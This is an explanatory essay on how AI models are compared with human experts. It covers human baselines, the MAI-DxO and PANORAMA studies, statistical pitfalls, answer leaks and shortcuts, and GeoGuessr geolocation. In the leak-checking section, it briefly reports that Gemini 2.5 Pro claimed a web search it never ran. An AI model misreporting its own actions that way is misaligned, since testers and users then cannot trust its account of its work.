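In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the review found faults including small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for humans and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

The FrontierMath competition shows why these faults matter, although Epoch AI openly discusses the competition's limits. The model solved five of the 23 problems (22%) and the average team solved between four and five (19%), so the model led by less than one problem. Also, 70% of the questions came from the benchmark's hardest tier, which makes up only 40% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score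 about 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually scored 19%, so Epoch AI doubts that the adjustment is sound.

Readers often can't make such corrections because reports leave out the necessary details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit for the humans. Missing details can hide large effects. The published human score on V\*, a test of finding small details in pictures, is about 99%, while Kang and colleagues measured at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions.

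*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, says that a report should include the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure that the researchers used for the model, they should explain why. For example, researchers who compared a model's average score with the best human score would have to justify that choice.

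### The dispute over MAI-DxO

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that a diagnostic program called MAI-DxO had solved difficult medical cases at more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The program has a language model play five members of a medical panel, including one who proposes diagnoses and one who challenges them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the program started with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Its most accurate version solved 85.5% of the cases.

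The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. They could take as long as they wanted on each case, but Microsoft asked them to finish as many as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases. The AI systems did at least as well on those cases as on the full set.

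Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the study took away textbooks, colleagues and other resources central to medical practice. They also say that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human ability, and that the journal chose the cases because they were unusual.

Nori and colleagues say they banned search because doctors could have found the published diagnoses online, and because some search engines add AI-generated summaries, which would have mixed the doctors' ability with an AI's. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, describe the restrictions as a way to make a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The researchers recruited generalists because the cases cover many fields, and they acknowledge that in practice these doctors might refer complex cases to specialists. They do not settle whether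 such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

The worry about published answers is reasonable, and it applies to the quiz study by Jin and colleagues. But that worry does not explain why the doctors had to work without colleagues. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* let 22 gastroenterologists consult colleagues while they worked on 67 hard cases in their own field.

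Search alone would probably not have closed the gap. In a trial reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 40 doctors correctly diagnosed 11.5% of rare-disease cases unaided and 28.0% with internet search. A similar improvement would raise the accuracy of Microsoft's doctors to somewhere between 36% and 49%, depending on whether one adds the same number of percentage points or multiplies by the same factor. This estimate is rough because the doctors and cases were different. The effect of using specialists, or a team of them, is much harder to guess because the study tested neither.

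The highest-scoring doctor got 41%. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20% and each completed 36 cases, the average number, the top score would still have been about 33% by luck. The highest scorer was probably better than the others, but luck may have widened the gap. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the simulated panel, so the panel was not the main source of the model's advantage.

The study is good evidence that the program outperformed generalists working alone and from memory on rare, difficult cases. People often cite it for a broader claim. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts the result under the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline" and mentions only in a note below the chart that the physicians were generalists without search.

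### The date when a model passes experts

The date when a model passes experts is a range because the baseline can vary so much. Suppose a model is right on 68% of cases at first and its error rate halves every year, so it reaches 84% after one year, 92% after two and 96% after three. Suppose also that five experts score 72%, 76%, 80%, 84% and 88% on the same cases. These numbers are invented, as are the scores for other working conditions and for the panel with shared mistakes.

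| Human baseline | Accuracy | When the model passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert, in a hurry | 70% | Month 1 |
| Average expert | 80% | Month 8 |
| Best expert | 88% | Month 17 |
| Panel of five, some shared mistakes | 90% | Month 20 |
| Average expert with the patient's history | 92% | Month 24 |
| Panel of five, unrelated mistakes | 94.4% | Month 30 |

Depending on the human comparison, the claim that the model has beaten experts could be true in the first month or still false more than two years later. Even with the same five people under the same conditions, the dates when the model passes the average expert and the panel are 22 months apart. Faster progress shortens this gap, which would be less than six months if the error rate halved every three months.

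RadLE shows part of such a range, since Gemini 3.0 Pro has passed the trainees but not the certified radiologists. RadLE-C, a newer test from the same laboratory, has 200 cases and also takes into account how confident each answer is. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758. Because the cases and the scoring changed, the results of the two tests can't be combined into a trend that would show when models will catch up.

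## Designing the comparison and reading its statistics

Researchers who have a sound answer key and suitable experts still have to decide what to measure, who reads which cases and how big a lead counts. If they decide after seeing the results, they can tilt the verdict without meaning to. PANORAMA is a good study for following the process from start to finish. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care*, compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The system's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88. (The paper came out online in November 2025 and in the January 2026 issue of *The Lancet Oncology*.)

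### Fixing the rules and hiding the cases

A study's endpoint is the measurement that decides its result. Alves and colleagues chose to compare the AI system's AUC with the radiologists' mean AUC. They registered their plan in *The PANORAMA Study Protocol* in January 2024, more than a year before they announced the final results of the competition that produced the system. Because they also measured sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, a team free to choose its endpoint after seeing the results would be tempted to lead with whichever measurement favoured its model.

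Choosing an endpoint also means deciding what counts as a mistake. PANORAMA's target was pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* describes five false positives, including a bile duct cancer invading the pancreas and a colon cancer that had spread. Flagging these two cancers counted as an error, even though a doctor would want to know about both.

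The organisers published scans from 2,224 patients for training and invited anyone to build a model. 432 people from 46 countries took part and submitted 258 algorithms. Teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on scans that the teams never saw. A small tuning set, also hidden, let teams check their progress, but only each team's last submission went on to the test. The organisers then combined the three best algorithms, from Siemens Healthineers, Cedars-Sinai and Guerbet Research, into one system. The radiologists agreed not to discuss the scans with anyone outside the organising team until the study was over.

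Cases meant to stay hidden can be made public by accident. In *Re-evaluation of the Development Phase*, Natalia Alves (2025) told participants that 14 of the 100 tuning scans were also in the public training data. The organisers removed them and recalculated the scores, which changed little.

Scores on tuning cases are a poor guide to the final result even without such a slip. Carey reported in *First PANORAMA findings support AI-based opportunistic screening* that the organisers' baseline model reached an AUC of 0.98 on the tuning set. The researchers expected the competition to improve on that model, yet the final system reached only 0.92 on the test. The drop may be partly because the test included patients from Sweden and Norway, while the training and tuning scans came from the Netherlands and the US.

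### Giving everyone the same scans

Suppose an expert reads 200 scans and gets 160 right, while a model gets 170 right. If they read different scans, one of them may have had an easier set, and the 95% interval for the model's five-point lead runs from about −2 to +12 points. If they read the same scans, researchers can set aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose only the model was right on 14 of the remaining scans and only the expert on 4. Two equally good readers would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the split were 30 to 20, the model would still lead by ten scans, but two equally good readers would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

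PANORAMA tested the AI system and the radiologists on the same 391 patients. An unusually hard set of scans would lower both AUCs, so researchers can estimate the difference between them more precisely than either AUC. The separate 95% intervals overlap, at 0.89 to 0.94 for the system and 0.85 to 0.91 for the radiologists, but this doesn't mean that the difference is due to chance.

No radiologist read all 391 scans. The organisers randomly assigned readers and scans to groups of 17 radiologists and about 98 scans, which makes roughly 6,700 readings. These are far from 6,700 independent pieces of evidence, because one person's readings all depend on that person's skill, and all readings of one scan depend on how hard it is. When every reader reads every case, the uncertainty in their average score is

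variance = (reader variance ÷ readers) + (case variance ÷ cases) + (remaining variance ÷ readings)

Suppose ten readers each read the same 100 cases and are right 80% of the time on average. Their true skill has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the share of readers who would get a given case right has a standard deviation of 30 points across cases. The variance of their average accuracy is then 64/10 + 900/100 + 636/1,000, or about 16, so the standard error is 4 points. Someone who treated the 1,000 readings as independent would calculate 1.3 points and might report a difference that doesn't exist. Using 100 readers would lower the standard error only to 3.1 points, and using 1,000 cases instead would lower it to 2.7, so a convincing study needs many readers and many cases.

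### Testing non-inferiority before superiority

Alves and colleagues first tested whether the AI system was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the radiologists by more than a margin of 0.05 in AUC. Only if it passed would they test whether it was better. Both verdicts depend on the 95% interval for the system's AUC minus the radiologists'. Here are four invented results:

| Interval for the difference | Verdict with a margin of 0.05 |
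|---|---|
| +0.01 to +0.07 | Non-inferior and superior |
| −0.03 to +0.03 | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
| −0.08 to +0.04 | Neither shown |
| −0.04 to −0.01 | Non-inferior, but worse |

As the last row shows, a large study can establish that a model is slightly worse than the experts, yet the model still qualifies as non-inferior because the whole interval lies inside the margin. Reports that a model "matches" doctors sometimes rest on a result like this, so the size of the margin matters. If radiologists have an AUC of 0.88, a model with a true AUC of 0.84 could qualify under a margin of 0.05. A team that chose its margin after seeing the data could declare almost any model non-inferior.

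The fixed order lets researchers run both tests with no more risk of a false claim than a single test carries. If the model is worse than the experts by more than the margin, researchers can make a false claim only if the model wrongly passes the non-inferiority test. If the model is within the margin but no better than the experts, non-inferiority is true and only a claim of superiority would be false.

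PANORAMA's system passed both tests, with p-values below 0.0001 for non-inferiority and of 0.001 for superiority. It was therefore better than the average radiologist under these conditions, but the size of its lead is less certain. A lead of 0.04 with a two-sided p-value of 0.001 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06.

### Comparing sensitivities at the same specificity

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show cancer. A radiologist flags 80 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy scans, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A second reader copies the radiologist's answers, then tosses a coin for each unflagged scan and flags it on heads. On average, the second reader flags ten of the 20 missed cancers, which raises sensitivity to 90%, and 405 more healthy scans, which lowers specificity to 45%. If a report compared only sensitivity, the second reader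 would appear better than the radiologist.

PANORAMA's radiologists, for example, rated their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 5. If ratings of 1 or more count as positive, their sensitivity is 96.1% and their specificity is 44.2%. If only ratings of 2 or more count, the figures are 85.6% and 73.8%. At the cut-off that best balanced its two error rates, the AI system had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 84.6%. That sensitivity looks far worse than the radiologists' 96.1%, but the AI system's specificity is much higher than the 44.2% that accompanies it.

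To compare them fairly, researchers move the model's cut-off until it has the same specificity as the radiologists and then compare sensitivities, or do the reverse. OncoDaily and a clinician's summary, *AI detecting early pancreatic cancer from CT scan* (2026), give the resulting counts:

| Radiologists' cut-off | Held equal | Radiologists | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Sensitivity, 96.1% | 138 false positives | 85 false positives | 38% fewer |
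| 2 or more | Specificity, 73.8% | 21 missed cancers | 13 missed cancers | 38% fewer |
| 2 or more | Sensitivity, 85.6% | 65 false positives | 48 false positives | 26% fewer |

These counts resolve a disagreement in the coverage. Radboudumc's *Diagnostics for pancreatic cancer improve with the help of AI* (2025), a press release from the hospital that led the study, says that the system produced 38% fewer false positives. OncoDaily's *PANORAMA Study* says that it detected 38% more cancers. The paper's abstract contains neither figure. The press release's figure is correct at the more sensitive cut-off. OncoDaily's is wrong, because 38% is the reduction in missed cancers. The system found 131 cancers and the radiologists found 123, an increase of 6.5%. A 38% increase would be about 170 cancers, which is impossible with only 144 patients with cancer.

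The press release also misreports the AUCs as accuracy, stating that the AI was right on 92% of scans and the radiologists on 88%. At its best-balanced cut-off, the AI classified about 85% of the scans correctly.

Averaging radiologists' sensitivities and specificities can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists use different cut-offs. One has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and the other has 95% and 50%. Their averages are 82.5% and 70%. But at a specificity of 70%, either might have a sensitivity of 87%, because their shared ROC curve bows above the straight line between the two points. A model with exactly their skill would then appear to beat them by 4.5 percentage points in sensitivity. This effect may have enlarged the gaps in the table above. It does not affect the mean of the radiologists' individual AUCs, which is one reason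 to give more weight to PANORAMA's primary endpoint.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by plotting each person separately against the model's curve. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* did this with 33 readers and the PANDA model, and every reader fell below the curve for detecting lesions. However, the readers saw scans taken without the injected contrast agent that doctors normally use when they suspect pancreatic cancer.

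### What PANORAMA leaves open

The 68 radiologists had no clinical history, earlier scans or laboratory results, and they could not ask a colleague. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, note that radiologists routinely discuss difficult cases, and that the readers knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer, which may have helped both the radiologists and the AI. In a hospital, the tumour may appear on a scan ordered for another reason.

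An earlier study suggests that the missing information could matter a great deal. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, which had a similar design, 62 radiologists read scans for the study. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the AI system outperformed these radiologists but did not show non-inferiority to the readings made during routine multidisciplinary care. This doesn't prove that the system was worse than routine care.

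PANORAMA's two sides also differed in that the AI system was a panel of three models, while the human figure was an average of individual radiologists. About 17 radiologists read each scan, so the study could have pooled their ratings and compared the AI system with a human panel. Without that comparison, it supports a claim about the average radiologist but not about a group.

The mix of patients also affects how often the AI system's flags are correct. In the reader study, 37% of patients had the cancer. With a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 84.6%, about 76% of the patients the system flagged had it. Hunsaker and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.56% among people at high risk because of their family history. In 1,000 such people, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 13 correct flags and 152 false alarms, so only 8% of those flagged would have the cancer, even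 though the AUC would be unchanged.

None of this measures whether patients do better, because the researchers used scans from past patients and the AI's output did not influence anyone's treatment. Even a system that led to earlier diagnoses might not lengthen lives. If a patient dies in 2031 either way, learning of a tumour in 2028 instead of 2030 means surviving three years after diagnosis instead of one. Because of this effect, called lead-time bias, researchers need to compare death rates between groups of patients with and without the system. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, found no study showing that the use of AI had changed the stage at which doctors find this cancer, the share of patients who have surgery or how long patients live. Alves and colleagues write of "potential" to improve outcomes, which is a hypothesis to test in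 a trial.

### How much a small test can show

Many comparisons have far fewer cases than PANORAMA. The certified radiologists' 83% on RadLE, for instance, came from 50 cases. For a score p on n cases, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a score of 83% on 50 cases, the interval is 70% to 91%. With 200 cases it would be 77% to 88%, and with 1,000, 81% to 85%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases. The formula is for a single reader's score, so an average of several readers also needs the adjustment for reader variation described above.

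A test with an interval this wide can still detect a very large difference. Fifty cases are enough to show that a model scoring 51% is behind experts scoring 83%, but too few to rank it against trainees scoring 45%, because a six-point difference is only three cases.

Matches are shorter still, and in a five-round match, such as the one between OpenAI's o3 and the GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson, a player who wins only 40% of rounds in the long run would win 32% of the time. Even a 5–0 result is weak evidence, since one of two equal players would sweep the match 6.25% of the time. Points give some information about the size of each win, but one guess on the wrong continent can outweigh four good rounds. A match would need about 780 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that a player who wins 55% of rounds is better than the opponent. Even a convincing win over one opponent doesn't show how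 many other players the winner would beat.

### Tests that are too easy

A ceiling effect occurs when a test leaves the best readers too little room to differ. Suppose everyone reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and of the ten hard scans that remain, an expert gets five right and a model gets nine. Their scores of 95% and 99% look similar, although the model made one-fifth as many mistakes. On a test of only hard scans, the scores would be 50% and 90%.

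A high human score can also make superiority impossible to demonstrate. In a paired comparison at the usual 5% threshold, a model must be right on at least six cases that the expert got wrong, even if there are no cases where only the expert was right. If the expert errs on 1% of cases, demonstrating that even a flawless model is better would take about 600 cases. In a test that large, the answer key may contain more errors than the expert made.

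Harder cases help the comparison, as long as they aren't chosen based on one side's mistakes. A test built from scans that radiologists missed in practice is biased against radiologists, so a model will look better by comparison. Choosing cases by an independent measure, such as tumour size, is safer.

PANORAMA had few of the hardest cases. The tumours in the study averaged about 31 mm, and only 6% were at the earliest stage, T1. If the reader study had the same proportion, it included about nine such tumours. A model could be much better or much worse than radiologists on those nine with little effect on its overall AUC. Early tumours are also where a better reader could help patients most.

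### Repeated runs and the best of many models

A specialist model usually gives the same output each time it processes the same scan. General-purpose models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change between runs. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of runs and researchers run it five times, its expected average accuracy is 60%. The majority answer has a 68% chance of being right, and there is a 99% chance that at least one answer is right. The average is the fair comparison with a doctor who reads each scan once, while the majority vote is closer to a panel of doctors. The 99% figure is useful only if there is a separate way to identify the right answer.

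Running a model repeatedly on the same cases doesn't replace testing it on more cases. Ten runs on 50 cases produce 500 answers, and treating them as independent would narrow the interval around 83% to about 79–86%. But if the model gives the same answer to each case every time, the last nine runs add no information and the interval is still 70–91%. Researchers should average the runs for each case first, then calculate the uncertainty across the 50 cases.

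Testing many models creates a problem similar to picking the top scorer among many radiologists. Suppose 20 models are exactly as good as the experts, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better by luck. If their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if the models make similar mistakes, but researchers still need to correct for the other 19 when they report the winner. They can name the model in advance, require stronger evidence or test the winner on fresh cases.

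PANORAMA's selection has some of this problem. Alves told participants that the organisers would choose the winners by their results on the hidden test, so some of the scans used to pick the three algorithms were probably also used in the comparison with radiologists. If 20 equally good finalists had AUCs that varied by luck with a standard deviation of 0.01, the top three would score about 0.015 too high on average. If the combined system's AUC were inflated by the same amount, correcting for it would shrink the system's lead over the radiologists from 0.04 to about 0.025. The system would still be comfortably non-inferior, but the case for superiority would be weaker.

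There is some evidence that the inflation was smaller. The system also reached an AUC of 0.92 on the full test cohort of 1,130 patients. According to PANORAMA's website, the organisers planned to rank the entries on 400 hidden scans. If they did, most of the 1,130 patients' scans were not used to choose the winners.

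## Ruling out leaks and shortcuts

A model can beat experts on a test with a sound answer key and a large sample, yet lack the skill the test is meant to measure. Sometimes the answer leaks, reaching the model by a route other than the picture, or the model uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not the evidence the model is supposed to use.

### Four ways an answer can leak

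The model may have seen the test items in training. General-purpose models learn from much of the public internet, which includes journal quizzes and their answers. Suppose experts score 75% on a test and a model would score 70% on cases that are new to it. If the model has memorized the answers to 30% of the cases, it scores 79% and appears to beat the experts. Testers can check for this with images that have never been online. New images may be harder, so the experts should take both the old test and the new one. If only the model's score falls, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

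The image file may contain the answer. Phones often save GPS coordinates with a photograph, and the header of a medical image can name the hospital and the scanner. Testers can strip this metadata, but making a clean copy may also blur the picture, which could itself lower the score. Planting false coordinates, as Sam Patterson did in the match against o3, is a more direct check, because a model that relies on them will guess near the false location. The false location should be plausible. A model might ignore Brazilian coordinates attached to a photo of a snowy Norwegian road but still use correct coordinates when it has them.

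A model with web search may find the original picture or the published diagnosis. Testers should turn web search off and check the software's log to confirm that no search ran, because a model may report a search that it never ran, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in tests by Talreja and colleagues.

Conversation history can also reveal the answer. A chatbot with access to a user's travel plans can use them to guess where the user's holiday photos were taken. Private photos, like those the writer Scott Alexander gave o3, are unlikely to be in the training data, but they make a leak from conversation history more likely because they show places from the user's own life. Testers can rule this out by starting each case in an empty session, with memory off and the same neutral prompt.

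### Networks that recognised the hospital

Even without metadata, a picture can reveal where it came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and New York's Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested it on new images from both, and on 3,807 images from an Indiana hospital network not used in training. According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

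| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The AUC of 0.931 is misleading. The model scored 0.815 in Indiana, but it did no better within Mount Sinai, so the drop doesn't show that it stopped working at a new site. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs that make up the AUC therefore compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a program could order all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

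To find out whether networks could do this, the team trained one to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image to distinguish left from right. Most other regions also revealed the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that the emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and that the hospital stored images from those machines with black and white inverted.

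These results show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The team therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on their combined images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the rise on the combined images is strong evidence that the networks used the difference between the hospitals.

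### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of this problem. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly in the combined data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), trained networks in the same way as these developers. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with negative images from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that the CheXNet team used. For the second, they took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to be safer.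 Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. The networks lost roughly half of their AUC's margin over chance (0.5), which a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School describes as accuracy falling by half. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found a similarly steep drop in three models that other teams had already published.

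A model's performance can drop at a new site for reasons other than shortcuts. For example, the images in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish data so that only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

To find the shortcut, they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then edited the images to test whether these other features affected the output. In one example, they replaced the marker on a negative image with the marker from a positive one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about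 one in a million to about 50%. Almost all of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a smaller effect.

Testing on the second dataset could not expose every shortcut. Networks that had learned to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, could still do so at new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, shortcuts may also account for part of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76.

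### Medical questions answered without the image

General-purpose models can also get answers from the wording of a question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Judged only by its scores, it would have seemed to read X-rays better than radiologists. General-purpose models have not had this training, so the result shows that the wording can give away answers, but not how much those models benefit.

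To measure that, the team removed the images from six benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. This figure overstates the leak because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, report results that are easier to compare with chance. They chose 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%. The images clearly helped, but both models also beat chance without them, so something else helped too.

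The models may have memorised the questions, which are available online. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which is chance level, so its advantage had depended on the original options. It may have recognised them from training, or they may have made the right answer easier to guess, since question writers tend to choose diseases that resemble it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised accuracy, which is consistent with both explanations.

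An image-free test can underestimate the leak if it tells the model that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Testers also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images in Gu and colleagues' test because it often declined to answer, as a doctor should when the image is missing.

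Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so the resulting scores are too low to measure how well a model interprets images.

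Removing the image also doesn't show how a model answers when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available systems on yes-or-no questions, replacing each X-ray with another patient's. A perfect reader would always change its answer when the new X-ray had the opposite answer, and never when it had the same one. Four of the systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers in the first case and 18–26% in the second, so they used the image but not reliably.

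Another system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question, so it scored 100% on a set of 80 X-rays that all contained the finding in question. Three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81% on the same set. On a set of 200 X-rays, half of them without the finding, no system scored above 73%, and the two radiologists who read them scored 82% and 86%.

### Street View cues: shortcut or expertise?

In geolocation, the equipment that took the picture can be a shortcut, like the hospital's metal marker. Talreja and colleagues' expert players cite "meta information", which includes the Street View car, the camera quality and the map coverage. Part of the car is sometimes visible, such as the raised air intake that players recognise in much of Kenya. Google has used several generations of camera, so the sharpness and colours of an image can rule out countries where a particular generation was never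 used. Even before a round begins, players can rule out places that Google has not photographed, such as most of mainland China. Models trained on Street View can learn all of these cues, which don't help them locate ordinary holiday photos.

Whether such a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. Recognising the car is part of being good at GeoGuessr, so a model that beats champions partly by recognising it has still won fairly. But if the claim is that the model is better at locating photographs in general, the car is a shortcut for both the model and the champions. Both would probably score lower on ordinary photographs, and the Street View result can't show whose score would fall further.

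A practical test for whether a cue is a shortcut is whether it will still be present, and still point to the same answer, where people plan to use the model. Anyone's photograph of the same road will show the eucalyptus trees and road markings, but not the Street View car.

Some medical cues are harder to classify. In the Allen School's article, DeGrave gives the example of a model that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. The link between age and COVID-19 may hold in every hospital. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, and will count it twice if they assume the model's answer comes only from signs of disease in the lungs.

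Extra information can also favour the humans. The experts in Talreja and colleagues' study sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have, to work out which hemisphere they were in.

### A test protocol

Testers should change one thing at a time, so that they can tell what caused any change in the score.

| Check | What the result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
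| Use new private images alongside old public ones | If only the model's score falls on the new images, it had probably learned the old items or their patterns | Cues that both sets share, such as the same type of camera |
| Strip the metadata, then plant plausible false data | If guesses move towards the false location, the model relies on metadata | Whether a model that ignores false data would use correct data |
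| Remove the image without comment | If accuracy stays above chance, the question or prompt leaks answers | Whether the model uses the image when it has one |
| Substitute an image with a different answer | If the model's answer stays the same, it is not using the image for that case | Which part of the image matters when the answer does change |
| Crop or mask part of the image | If hiding a marker or the camera car lowers the score more than hiding a random patch does, the model uses that cue | Cues elsewhere in the image |
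| Test at an outside site | If the model's lead over the experts disappears, it may depend on cues from the original site | Shortcuts that work at both sites, and differences in patients or labels |
| Switch off tools and clear the history | If the score falls, the model was getting outside help | Answers memorised in training |

For geolocation, an "outside site" means photographs from ordinary phones and cameras. The image-free check also works on written reasons. Talreja and colleagues used a version of it when they had a model invent a reasoning chain from the location alone.

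Testing at an outside site is often the most expensive check, but a model can pass it and still be useless. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that has learned to detect the tube might score well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testers can catch this by scoring the model separately on patients without tubes.

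Experts should take the altered tests too, because a result that seems to expose a model's shortcut may also occur in humans. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the area of each X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 X-rays, three general-purpose and medical models changed 21–28% of their correct answers, while two radiologists changed 38% and 13% of theirs. The models' low rates therefore don't by themselves show that they relied on the wrong part of the image. Evidence can lie outside the marked area, and one of the two radiologists judged only half of the marks accurate.

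Testing both the model and a human expert without a suspected shortcut also shows whether the shortcut explains the model's lead. Suppose a model names the right country for 92% of a large set of Street View images and a human champion does so for 90%. After testers hide the car and give all the images the same sharpness and colour, the model scores 85% and the champion 88%. Both used clues from the car and camera, but the model relied on them more, which explains its lead.

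## Photo geolocation: models against top GeoGuessr players

In photo geolocation, a photo's coordinates give the correct answer, so arguments about whether models have surpassed the best players are about which people took the test, what they could see and which errors counted.

### From im2gps to PIGEON

Haas and colleagues trace modern photo geolocation to im2gps, a system James Hays and Alexei Efros built in 2008. It searched a collection of photographs with known locations for the ones that looked most like the new picture, a method that needs an enormous collection to cover the whole planet. In 2016, Google's PlaNet instead divided the world into cells and used a neural network to predict which one a photograph came from. PlaNet placed 24.5% of the 237 im2gps test photographs within 25 km of their true locations, and by 2023 the best system did so for about half.

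PIGEON, from 2023, picks a cell first and then searches for similar photographs inside it.

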